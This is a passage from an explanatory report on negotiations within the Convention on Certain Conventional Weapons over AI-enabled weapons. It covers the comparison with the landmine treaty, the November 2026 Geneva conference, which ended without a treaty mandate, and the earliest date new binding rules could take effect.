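Opponents can reasonably reply that a treaty without the main military powers would achieve little. The obvious comparison is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which states negotiated outside the CCW after talks there had produced only partial restrictions. Most countries joined, and the treaty changed a great deal of behaviour even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Many armies destroyed their stocks. But since late 2025, five European members that border Russia have felt threatened and left.

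Some states resist even starting negotiations on a treaty, though they could stay out of it. One reason may be that they expect other governments or courts to cite the text against them even if they never sign. Türkiye suggested this concern on the last evening of the September session, when it stated that accepting the report didn't mean it regarded the wording as settled customary law.

### The November conference

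The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the same goal (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

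The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, after overnight talks, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed instead that the expert group will work on an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist attributes the result to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel.

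Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Human Rights Watch called the results "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The Swiss view is fair in that the group has moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting one. But the consensus rule still applies, so the states that blocked a treaty mandate this year can block a binding protocol in 2028.

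Even if they relent, a protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, and it binds only states that have accepted it. New binding rules from these talks are therefore unlikely to apply to any state before the middle of 2029.
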